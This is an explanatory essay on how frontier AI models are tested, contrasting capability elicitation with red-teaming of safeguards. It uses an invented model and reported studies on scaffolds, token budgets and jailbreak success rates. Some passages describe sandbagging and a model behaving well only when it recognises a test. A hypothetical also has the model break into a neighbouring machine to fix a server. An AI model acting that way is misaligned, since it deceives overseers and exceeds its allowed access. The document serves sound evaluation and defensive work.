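# The gap between capability evaluation and adversarial red-teaming of AI models

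## What are the two kinds of test, and what lies between them?

AI developers, government institutes and independent evaluators test powerful AI models to learn whether the models could do serious harm or help someone else do it. Most of these tests are one of two kinds. In a *capability evaluation*, testers estimate what a model can do by trying to get its best performance, usually with some of its protections switched off. In *adversarial red-teaming*, testers estimate how well protections hold by having people or programs play an attacker and try to make a model or product do what it should refuse.

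Separate teams often run the two tests on different versions of the same model, and the developer considers both sets of results when deciding whether to release the model. This division makes sense because measuring an ability and attacking a product take different skills, but it leaves some risks that neither team covers. For instance, if the capability team never draws out a dangerous ability, the developer has no reason to build protections against it, and the red team has no reason to look for it.

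### One model, tested twice

Suppose a company has trained a model, Heron, which it wants to sell as a chat assistant and coding agent. (Heron and all its figures are invented.) The company worries that criminals could use Heron to break into corporate networks. To make this worry testable, it writes a *threat model*, a description of who might do harm, with what skill, money and access, and by what route. Heron's threat model describes a small criminal group with some programming skill, a few thousand dollars and ordinary paid accounts. The company also sets a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which it promises stronger protections or a halt. The threshold is solving 20 of 50 tasks on a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network where a model can attempt a whole attack without hurting anyone.

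The capability team tests a *helpful-only model*, a version of Heron that the company trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. A low score from the ordinary version would be hard to interpret, because a model scores zero whether it refuses a task or can't do it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, makes this point in a 2025 report. *Frontier Capability Assessments* lists, as a good practice, checking whether a low score comes from refusals or from *sandbagging*, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test.

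With plain prompts, Heron solves 6 tasks. The team then spends three weeks on *elicitation*, drawing out the model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. They build a *scaffold*, software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts so that it can act as an agent. They also raise its *test-time compute*, the amount of computing it may use on a task after training, which evaluators usually count in tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). Heron now solves 23 tasks, though its trained parameters have not changed.

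How hard to push a model depends on what the tester wants to know. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, treats elicitation as work toward the relevant level of ability, which need not be the model's maximum. Modest effort may be enough to forecast how Heron will serve ordinary customers, but it won't be enough if the threat model includes motivated criminals. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and says current methods are often inconsistent.

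Since 23 is over the threshold, the company adds *safeguards*, measures to stop users from getting harmful help. Some are model-level, such as training Heron to refuse. Others are system-level, meaning they surround the model, such as classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) and account monitoring. Developers tend to combine safeguards because each one lets some harmful help through. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with more than 100 expert advisers, gives the example of a safety-trained model combined with input filters, output filters and content monitors.

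Then the red team gets Heron as a customer would. A dozen testers have two weeks to make it help with a break-in. They are looking for a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. They find four, and the company fixes them. Nobody finds another in the last three days, and then the company releases Heron.

Its two results, "23 of 50" and "four jailbreaks, all fixed", can't be combined to show how many of the 50 tasks a customer could finish using the shipped product with its safeguards. Nobody measured that, although it is closer to what the company wanted to know.

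A result of 23 out of 50 also doesn't show how much the criminals would gain. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, distinguishes whether a model is capable from whether it is useful to someone who already has a search engine. *Uplift* is the usual word for how much better people do at a task with the model than with the other means they have. The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways developers get from scores to a judgement about danger. They can compare the new model with an older one already judged safe. They can test for a bottleneck, a skill that experts think stands between an amateur and serious harm, such as laboratory technique in biology. Or they can simulate a long stretch of the harmful project and have novices attempt it with and without the model, which takes the most people and time but relies least on guesses about where the bottleneck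 is.

### Where the practices came from

Red-teaming comes from computer security, where a red team imitates a realistic attack on an organisation to find its weak points. According to *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023), security engineers inside the company traditionally did this work, looking for weak points and then for ways to fix them.

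Red-teaming of language models brought in people from outside security. In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting experts to probe GPT-4, eventually 41 of them, from fields including chemistry, law and healthcare. They tested early versions of the model and versions with protections still in development. OpenAI summarised the results in the GPT-4 System Card, an early example of the document developers use to report their tests. Microsoft, which was putting GPT-4 into its search engine, ran two rounds of red-teaming. More than 20 specialists explored the raw model without Microsoft's protections, and later more than 50 attacked the product, Bing Chat, with protections in place. *What is red teaming?*, an October 2023 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, describes both companies' work. The Bing Chat team started from a list of risks that the raw-model team had drawn up, and still found new ones.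 This is one case, reported by Microsoft itself, but it is decent evidence that testing a raw model isn't enough to establish how the product will behave.

Capability evaluation got its formal role from the safety frameworks that companies began publishing in 2023. In these, a developer names in advance the abilities it would consider intolerable without stronger safeguards, so someone has to test whether a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, counts twelve companies with such a policy. According to Bengio and colleagues, the frameworks commonly require a capability evaluation before the developer adds safeguards, and afterwards an analysis of the remaining risk or a *safety case* (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use). Red-teaming often informs that later step, so it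 tends to come after capability evaluation.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published in December 2024, sorts tests by method and purpose. The methods are benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), red-teaming exercises, and controlled trials with human subjects. The taxonomy distinguishes red-teaming from capability evaluation by its "level of adversarialness", meaning how it simulates the behaviour of a particular threat actor. On this account, the two differ in degree. Tests also differ in purpose. A maximal capability evaluation estimates the upper limit of a harmful ability before safeguards are added, a safeguard evaluation estimates how much of that ability remains within reach afterwards, and an uplift study compares people with and without the model.

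A test can use the method of one kind and serve the purpose of the other, which explains most of the confusion over names. In 2023, for example, Anthropic used red-teaming methods to evaluate capability. It spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts in what it called red teaming. It taught the experts to jailbreak its models and gave them an interface without the monitoring on its public products. The aim was to assess the models' knowledge, and the main findings were that the models sometimes produced expert-level knowledge and that larger models did better.

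Other bodies have used the term just as loosely. *Red teaming for GenAI harms*, from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, says the UK institute uses red teaming to test both model capabilities and safeguards. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* lists "Model Evaluations and Red Teaming" as a single practice. The Frontier Model Forum's own 2025 report counts expert-led red-teaming among capability evaluations but excludes tests of new safeguards from its scope. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a critique of the field, found the description of red-teaming in the 2023 US executive order on AI "strikingly vague". The Forum's taxonomy still has "preliminary" in its title, and its *Publications* list, which runs to July 2026, shows no general successor. Readers of a system card will learn more from which version of the model a team tested, and with what access,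 than from the team's name.

The division of labour between the two kinds of test is clearer than the terms used for them. The International Network's guidance deals mostly with capability evaluations. It excludes several related kinds of test, including red-team tests of safeguards, uplift studies, and tests of how a model tends to behave, but it recommends using different kinds of test in layers. It also tells evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off and why, so that readers can at least see which kind of test a score belongs to.

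### When two separate tests are enough

Testing ability and safeguards separately is safe if two conditions hold:

- **Condition A.** With safeguards off, the testers get at least as much from the model as any attacker could.
- **Condition B.** The safeguard test covers every route an attacker has.

Let *T* be the testers' best score with safeguards off, *K* the best score any attacker could reach, and *L* the threshold. The developer sees only *T*, but the danger depends on *K*. Under condition A, *K* ≤ *T*, so if *T* < *L*, then *K* < *L*, and the developer can release the model without the stronger safeguards. Without condition A, a low *T* does not show that *K* is below *L*. Heron's 6 out of 50 was a genuine result, well under the threshold of 20, but a company that stopped there would have released, without the stronger safeguards, a model that could score 23.

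If *T* reaches *L*, the case for release rests on the safeguards and therefore on condition B. An attacker needs only one way past them, however many the red team has closed. Condition A still matters, though less visibly, because the developer uses capability results to decide which abilities to guard.

No test would be good enough if "any attacker" included one with unlimited money. The Forum recommends tying a maximal capability evaluation to a specific adversary, such as someone who abuses paid access, or someone who steals the model's parameters but lacks the computing power or data to retrain it much. This makes condition A achievable, but the condition then holds only for the attackers the company thought of.

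The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025) comes close to both conditions. Companies that sign it promise that their evaluators will at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misusers, which is nearly condition A. They also promise to test their safeguards against adversarial pressure such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, which is a good part of condition B. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. The Forum's taxonomy, by contrast, gives prompting as the main tool of a safeguard evaluation, so a company could follow it and never check what happens to its safeguards when somebody retrains the model.

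It is unclear whether anyone can show that condition A holds. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argued that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's ability but not upper bounds. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better scaffold or more training, and testers have no principled way to tell whether they elicited its best performance. They cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type. When other researchers gave the same model a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

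Strictly, the argument applies to any kind of testing, since no run of failures proves that success is impossible. A developer doesn't need a true upper bound if it knows roughly how far *K* might exceed *T*, because it can act while the score is still that far below the threshold. Bengio and colleagues note that company frameworks differ in the buffers they leave. Barnett and Thiergart's point still matters because nobody knows how big the buffer should be. In their example, a single attempt would have needed a buffer of 66 percentage points, which would stop almost any release. That example is extreme, but they also point to benchmarks where the same model's score rose more gradually as people got better at using it.

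Barnett and Thiergart were less pessimistic about misuse. To rule it out, evaluators need only outperform the attackers, and they thought evaluators could probably outperform amateurs, partly because evaluators can use helpful-only models and fine-tuning that outsiders lack. They doubted that evaluators could match a hostile state. They also pointed out that evaluators lose this advantage if someone steals the model's parameters, so condition A depends partly on the company's security.

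Condition B is no easier to show. Bengio and colleagues say that red teams, unlike fixed benchmarks, can adapt to the system they are testing and search for its worst behaviour. But they warn that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, since flaws often escape detection, particularly when a red team has limited access or resources. Results also vary with who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they make and what tools the model can use. Some researchers question whether red-teaming results are reproducible at all. Heron's three quiet days at the end of testing could equally mean that the safeguards were sound or that the testers had run out of ideas.

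So the two tests share a weakness. A solved task or a discovered jailbreak is strong evidence, but failing to get either is much weaker evidence, and developers rely mostly on these failures when they declare a model safe to release.

### Four ways the conditions fail

Too little testing effort breaks condition A directly. The testers may have had only a few days, little compute or a poor scaffold, and someone outside with more patience then gets more from the same model. Condition A can also break after release. The AI Security Institute lists later changes that may raise what users get from a model, including new tools, access to fine-tuning, and third-party agent software. Heron could pass in March and be over the threshold by September without any change to its parameters.

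Retraining can break both conditions at once. It matters most for an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. If Heron were open-weight, its classifiers and account monitoring would stay on the company's servers, and a user could try to train away its refusals. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have bypassed state-of-the-art safeguards with simple modifications to a model. An attacker who can retrain Heron may also add skills that the capability team never tested for. A similar problem arises for a closed model if its developer sells fine-tuning as a service or someone steals the parameters.

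A *misuse chain* is a harmful project whose steps are spread across several requests, accounts, tools or models. The condition in doubt here is B, because a red team that judges one conversation at a time can pass every step and miss the project. The Frontier Model Forum's biology taxonomy divides the making of a biological threat into six stages, from ideation to amplifying the effects of an attack, and much of what someone asks along the way could look like ordinary science. Anthropic observed in 2023 that a single alarming answer isn't enough to cause real-world harm, because an attacker needs reliable help across many tasks. That is a reason not to read too much into one jailbreak, and equally a reason not to be reassured by many harmless-looking answers, especially when some of them came from another company's model, which Heron's red team had no reason to test.

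Both conditions are about attackers, so neither covers what the model does without one. Suppose a customer asks Heron to get a failing server running again, and Heron breaks into a neighbouring machine because that is the quickest fix. The cyber range showed that Heron could do this, but the red team never saw it happen because they spent their two weeks asking for break-ins and checking whether Heron refused. The company had no test of propensity, which is what the model tends to do when nobody asks for harm. Barnett and Thiergart considered testing for this the hardest part of the problem. Evaluators can set up situations that tempt a model to misbehave, but a model that recognises the test may behave well only while it lasts. It may also sandbag on the cyber range, in which case *T* is too low and condition A fails too.

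## How much does the tester's effort change a capability score?

Three weeks of elicitation raised the invented model Heron's score from 6 of 50 tasks solved to 23. Real models' scores can change just as much. No team can try every prompt, tool and computing budget, so testers need a way to decide which failures deserve more work and when to stop.

### From a first run to a final score

METR (2024) published a step-by-step procedure for this, which starts with two sets of tasks. Testers improve their set-up as much as they like on a development set and keep a separate test set for the final score, so that they don't tune the agent to the tasks it will be scored on.

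The model needs enough training to follow instructions and use tools. It also needs a scaffold that lets it reason in writing before it acts, use a command line, and keep track of tasks too long for its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). If the testers have several versions of the model or scaffold, they should use whichever scores highest.

Testers then run the model and read the transcripts of its failures. METR sorts these failures by how easily someone could fix them. A *spurious* failure has little to do with ability, and a small repair removes it on nearly every task. For example, the agent's code may cut off the instructions, or the model may refuse the task or submit an unchecked answer with most of its token budget unused. A *real* failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a tricky technical concept. A failure can also involve a *tradeoff*,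 where a fix for one task would cause trouble on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but telling it to check less would hurt its performance on tasks where checking helps.

METR's rule of thumb is that an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could notice and correct a spurious failure. Such failures also tend to be consistent in direction. A model that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a correctable bias, whereas one that sometimes underestimates and sometimes overestimates probably lacks judgement.

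Under METR's approach, testers fix spurious failures even on the test set. They can repair the fault and rerun the task, patch the run by hand, or count the run as a success. METR allows the last option because it wants to estimate what moderate further effort would achieve without making the testers do all of it. Testers make a good-faith attempt to fix real failures on the development set through better prompts, tools or training, and any that remain on the test set count as failures. Failures that involve tradeoffs can be treated as either spurious or real. Testers may stop once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or once they have fixed the five most important causes and new ones keep appearing.

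Suppose that in 9 of its 44 initial failures, Heron stopped to ask a user for permission. The test has no user, so these failures are spurious, and correcting the prompt raises Heron's score from 6 tasks to 15. In another 8 failures, Heron lost track of which machines it had already searched. Better prompts don't help, so these look like real failures until the team builds a scaffold with a better memory, which lets Heron solve all 8 and raises its score to 23. Building the memory took most of the three weeks, so a team with less time would have reported 15.

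A team that stopped at 15 could still add a safety margin for what later work might bring out. In a companion protocol, METR (2024) recommends adjusting the score for further elicitation or training before comparing it with a threshold. To estimate roughly how large the adjustment should be, METR (2024) also ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks. In a simple scaffold, the raw model succeeded 5% of the time and OpenAI's June 2023 release 30%. METR then added tools, improved the prompts, and had the agent pick the best of eight candidate actions at every step. These changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Most of the gain therefore came from OpenAI's post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

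Heron also scored 30%, completing 15 of 50 tasks. Adding a margin of 8 points would raise that to 19 tasks, just under the threshold of 20, so the company would release Heron without stronger safeguards. METR warned that its estimate could be too low, partly because it lacked full access to GPT-4's parameters and had not tried many obvious techniques. A margin measured on one model may also be wrong for another.

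At the end of the procedure, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to prove them wrong. The testers also report any warning signs. If a model does badly even on easy tasks, the elicitation is probably poor. Somebody may be gaming the result if the score drops after the testers exclude or rerun some attempts.

METR called these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation that followed them. It estimated in *Resources*, a summary of its materials, that a small, experienced team could manage this much elicitation within a month. It also acknowledged that the result can err in both directions, since testers who label too many failures spurious will overestimate the model. Overestimating a model seems better than underestimating it when the test is meant to give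 early warning.

### Whose effort does the tester have to match?

METR's term "moderate" doesn't specify how much effort is enough. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, helps with this question by distinguishing two things a tester may want to bound. *Human-bounding elicitation* estimates how capable a human adversary could make the model by building scaffolds for it or training it further. *Generalization-bounding elicitation* estimates how dangerous the model could become if an input in deployment triggers behaviour that didn't appear in the test.

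When the adversary is human, the tester's team stands in for the attacker, so what matters is how their labour and skill compare. Redwood imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably be more numerous and more skilled than all the lone-wolf terrorists likely to try. The contractors couldn't match the whole open-source community, but they can read whatever it publishes, just as a terrorist can. A developer that keeps the model secure on its own servers and repeats the test as methods improve can notice a dangerous rise in ability and respond.

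Attackers also differ from one another. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks its researchers to consider how well an attacker can apply elicitation techniques, whether they know enough about the subject to write good prompts and judge the answers, and how much computing they can pay for. A test team with a virologist might get more from a model than a rich attacker without one, even if the team has a smaller token budget.

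Hiring more contractors helps much less with capabilities that a model doesn't show in testing but might show once deployed. Deliberate underperformance is the worrying cause, but Redwood describes more ordinary ones. For instance, a model that learned from human writing may approach a task as a person would, even when a less human approach would work better. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as human experts did. Testers who expect a model to work like a person could miss its best strategy.

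Helpful-only models remove some of these obstacles. Redwood argues that if helpfulness training includes some dangerous tasks, it will probably expose a model's aversion to harmful tasks and then remove it. But a model that underperforms only on a few important tests could still do so after this training.

Scaffolds and computing budgets matter for both kinds of elicitation, but they are most directly relevant to human attackers, who can download scaffolds and pay for computing power.

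### What a better scaffold adds

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, measured the effect of scaffolding on SWE-bench, a software engineering benchmark. It compared the strongest model in a minimal scaffold with the strongest model in the best scaffold built by outside developers. In late 2024, the better scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap has since narrowed, though AISI couldn't tell whether models had stopped needing elaborate scaffolds or the benchmark had become too easy to show a difference.

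For hacking, AISI's own staff spent two weeks improving one model's scaffold. They changed its command-line tool, its prompts and the way it handled long tasks, and the success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The new scaffold also needed only about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised one to reach a success rate of 25%, so a token limit that seems ample with a good scaffold can be quite restrictive with a poor one.

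AISI acknowledges that its own scores may be too low. It often can't fine-tune the models it tests, doesn't maximise their test-time compute, and doesn't always build a custom scaffold. If a government institute with early access to models has these limits, smaller evaluators probably have worse ones.

But more engineering doesn't always help. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with Anthropic's and OpenAI's commercial coding agents, which each company has optimised for its own models. It measured the *time horizon*, the length of task (in hours a skilled person would need) at which a model still succeeds at a given rate, here 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop of acting and looking at the result. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of random resamples of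 the results. GPT-5 did slightly worse in OpenAI's Codex than in METR's own scaffold, but the difference was not significant.

One likely reason is that companies build these products for people who check in on the agent as it works. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help, even though there was no user. A scaffold can even lower a score by accident. In METR's GPT-4 experiment, two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent, though all three used the same model.

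The evidence doesn't support a standard correction for scaffolding. The gain from changing the scaffold was large on SWE-bench in 2024, moderate on AISI's hacking tasks, and absent in METR's comparison, and a tester can't know how large it will be without trying more than one scaffold.

### Letting the model run longer

Test-time compute is easier to vary, since the tester only has to raise a limit. For a long time, raising it made little difference. METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by the time they had used 500,000 tokens, because models of that period tended to lose track of the task or get stuck after a mistake.

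In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, reported that this had changed. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each tested models from November 2025 and earlier on some of its private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps of the agent's loop. No context window holds that much, so both used a form of compaction, which condenses the agent's earlier history to let it continue.

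All the models did better with larger token budgets, and the newer ones gained most. They could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, so a tester who capped it at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't solve those tasks. The sample was too small for precise success rates, and the study covered only hacking.

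AISI's *More compute, more capability* went further in the summer. It used a stricter time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For models from the past year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI's earlier estimate that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months therefore partly reflected the 2.5-million-token cap used in those tests.

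An agent needs more tokens for tasks that would take a person longer. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens, and a week's work can take billions. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, while short ones still get a full attempt. One of AISI's cyber ranges would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it on less than 30 million tokens. This bias is a problem when testing for dangerous abilities, because a long, many-step attack is more worrying than a short exercise.

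*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how far this extends beyond hacking. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public benchmarks and added AISI's data from two hacking tests, for a total of 12 models. Every model got five attempts at each task, in the same simple scaffold with compaction. On the public benchmarks, models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. One version of the experiment told the model whether each answer was right, and the other did not.

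For the public benchmarks, they worked out the largest budget that published evaluations typically use and measured how much the models gained beyond it.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
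| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The two large gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve tasks. The gains in software were small for a different reason than in medicine. Evaluators already give software agents millions of tokens, and most of the improvement comes before that point. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 and 10 million tokens. Similarly, when METR raised Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 to 32 million tokens, the model's time horizon barely changed.

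HealthBench scores, on the other hand, levelled off within 16,000 tokens for every model. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, by running code or testing whether an exploit works, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. If that's right, token caps distort hacking evaluations much more than evaluations of medical advice. Hazardous biology might resemble medicine, because a model can't find out from a chat window whether an experiment worked, but none of these studies tested this.

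Even the HealthBench result depends on how the tester uses the tokens. A single long attempt barely raised the score, but when McFadyen and colleagues split the same token budget into ten separate attempts and kept the best, the average score rose from 0.50 to 0.78 on a pass-or-fail version of the benchmark. This method only works if somebody knows which attempt is best. The graders knew because they had a marking scheme written by doctors. A novice asking for medical or biological advice would not know, whereas a hacker soon finds out whether a break-in succeeded. Testers who keep the best of many attempts should therefore ask whether their attacker could also identify the best one.

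Limits can also distort comparisons between companies' models. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark on judging scientific ideas, raised the message limit from 15 to 50 in one test. Most models improved, but Claude models gained most steeply and GPT models tended to level off sooner. A low limit could therefore make a Claude model and a GPT model look closer in capability than they are.

Readers of published scores often can't check any of this. McFadyen and colleagues found that 42 of 61 sources reporting results on the five public benchmarks, including developers' own system cards, gave no token budget. In a 2026 review of ways to measure capability, METR sensibly argues that a single score is fine if a larger budget hardly changes it, but someone has to test the model at different budgets to find that out.

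### A threshold that a token cap hides

AISI gives a hypothetical case in which a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. A developer would notice the difference only if it set its token cap high enough.

AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Going from 2 to 50 million is a factor of 25, or about 4.64 doublings. The 25-point gain spread over 4.64 doublings gives about 5.4 points each. If *t* is the budget in millions of tokens, the success rate in percent is

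*s*(*t*) = 5 + 5.4 × log₂(*t* / 2)

If the developer has set its capability threshold at 20%, the model needs another 15 points. That takes about 2.8 doublings of the token budget, so the model crosses the threshold near 14 million tokens. At a cap of 10 million, it scores about 17.5%, and the developer would report a model below the threshold, even though this cap is four times the 2.5 million tokens AISI allowed in earlier work.

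The developer could have predicted this from the same runs that give the score at 10 million tokens, because they also show how many attempts had succeeded by 5 million, which is about 12% on this curve. A score that has just risen by more than 5 points in one doubling of tokens, and is 2.5 points below the threshold, is plainly not a ceiling. McFadyen and colleagues use a check of this kind. They convert the gain over the last doubling to a rate per tenfold increase in tokens, and treat anything below one percentage point as a sign that the curve is levelling off. In the example, the rate is almost 18 percentage points.

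Real curves won't be this smooth, particularly with few tasks, and a model can stay stuck for a long time before it solves something. METR also points out that scoring a long run as if it had stopped at 5 million tokens may give a different result from telling the agent at the start that it has only 5 million, since an agent that knows its budget can plan around it. These are reasons to put a wider margin of error around the estimate of 14 million, but they don't make 17.5% a safe result.

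### Would an attacker pay for it?

A criminal could plausibly afford to run a model for 50 million tokens, so a developer can't dismiss a score at that budget as unrealistic because of the cost. AISI's runs with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never as much as $60. Irregular's ranged from under $1 to about $20, with a few of the hardest approaching $100. Much of the token count comes from the agent rereading the same text. According to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), agents doing coding tasks repeatedly feed the same material back into the model, and this input makes up most of the cost. Providers usually charge much less for input that the model has recently processed.

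A single run may fail, so the better measure is Irregular's *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At AISI's actual average price of $10 per run and its hypothetical success rate of 30%, a success costs about $33. Heron's hypothetical criminals, with $3,000 to spend, could afford about 90 successes. Money would hardly limit them, though defended networks are harder than test tasks, and someone still has to set up the scaffold.

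AISI and Irregular predicted that cost per success would be high at very small budgets, where almost every attempt fails, then fall, and eventually rise again as more tokens go to runs that will not succeed. Their curves for difficult tasks had this shape. AISI and Irregular suggest that evaluators look for the budget where cost per success is lowest, to get a good estimate of capability without overspending.

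This could be bad advice for a threshold test. In the worked example, if tokens cost 20 cents per million (AISI's $10 spread over the full 50 million), the cost per success is lowest, at about $7, near 3 million tokens. But the model succeeds only about 8% of the time at that budget, far below the 20% threshold. That budget suits an attacker who will break into any network that happens to be weak, since many short attempts will find the easy ones. An attacker who wants one particular network will pay $33 or much more if the model can only get into it on a long run.

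The objection is partly right, depending on the threat model. A developer worried only about petty fraud could reasonably test on a low budget. Heron's company can't, given what the criminals it worries about can afford, and a company worried about hostile states certainly can't. METR's 2024 protocol, already more generous than most current practice, recommended spending at least twice what human labour on the task would cost. For AISI's 20-hour cyber range, assuming a specialist who charges $100 an hour, that would be at least $4,000 per attempt.

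The objection also weakens over time as prices fall. The METR review cites work showing that the cost of any fixed level of ability drops sharply, even though the cost of the best performance keeps rising. An attack that is too expensive for criminals when a model comes out may be affordable a year later.

A model with cheaper tokens can cost more per success. *OpenRUA* (2026), a study of AI agents that control robots, compares three Anthropic models. Sonnet 5 had the cheapest tokens but succeeded only 24% of the time and took a median of 301 turns, so each success cost $93.30. Each success cost $18.90 with Opus 5 and $11.20 with Fable 5.1, because both models succeeded about three times as often and in far fewer turns. Robot control is very different from hacking, but cost per success is calculated the same way, so an evaluator who wants to know what an attack costs has to measure it again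 with each new model.

Testers also have to pay for this effort. AISI's fuller evaluations involve 107 tasks with five attempts at each, or 535 runs. At $10 a run, that would cost about $5,400 per model, far less than the few million dollars METR had in mind for a complete evaluation. Staff time and the longest tasks would add to the $5,400.

Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart, but that it was hard to predict which new tasks a new model could do. A short test can therefore show that a model is better than the last one, but to find out whether it can now carry out a particular dangerous task, the tester still has to run it for longer.

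## How are safeguards tested, and what does a pass show?

Heron's score of 23 put it over the company's threshold, so the case for releasing it rests on its safeguards. The red team found four jailbreaks, the company fixed them, and no fifth turned up in the next three days. Whether that is enough depends on what the company wanted the safeguards to do, which it should have written down before testing began.

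### From a promise to a decision

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes a five-step procedure for developers. First, the developer states what its safeguards must achieve. It can usually do this by rewording its usage policy. For example, a ban on cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out. The developer should also state which attackers it has in mind and any assumptions it makes. For Heron, the requirement might be that the criminal group in its threat model can't use the product to break into a corporate network.

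Second, the developer lists its safeguards. *System safeguards*, such as refusal training and classifiers, limit what people can get from the product once they have access. *Access safeguards*, such as identity checks, keep attackers out. *Maintenance safeguards*, such as a routine for finding and fixing new jailbreaks, keep the others working. AISI leaves out security against model theft.

The third step is to collect evidence, which can come from red-teaming, fixed sets of harmful requests or automated attacks. The developer can test the safeguards all together or one at a time. Testing them one at a time shows how much each one stops. If Heron's classifier stops nearly everything and its refusal training stops very little, a single flaw in the classifier would remove most of the protection. AISI also wants third parties to gather some of the evidence, or at least to review it.

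Fourth, the developer plans how it will reassess the safeguards after release, since people keep inventing jailbreaks. Last, it decides whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to do so. AISI recommends showing this justification to outsiders and publishing a redacted version. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds an example safety case.

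Heron's company did only part of this. It had a threat model and did some red-teaming, but it had no plan to test again and based its decision on three quiet days.

The procedure doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. The report outlines "safeguard levels" that would match a product's protections to particular kinds of attacker. For now, developers and testers choose their own measures, and a model can look strong on one measure and weak on another.

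### How often does an attack work?

The simplest measures are the share of harmful requests that a model answers and the share of attacks that succeed. Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes attack success rates for dozens of models. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single attempt to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026. For chemical weapons, the rates were 1.4% and 5.7%.

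These numbers suit a threat model in which an attacker tries only once, but an attacker with a free afternoon can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of working, 24 attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one success.

Attempts to break safeguards aren't independent, as a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November shows. 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts worked. With more than 1,200 attempts per person, nearly everyone would have succeeded at least once if success were a matter of luck and everyone had tried equally hard. Only 1,179 people did, about 26%, and they averaged 133 successes each. Some of the others may have sent a few messages and left, but skill probably explains much of the gap. The 2.8% average therefore doesn't represent the typical contestant, who never succeeded, or the contestants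 who did.

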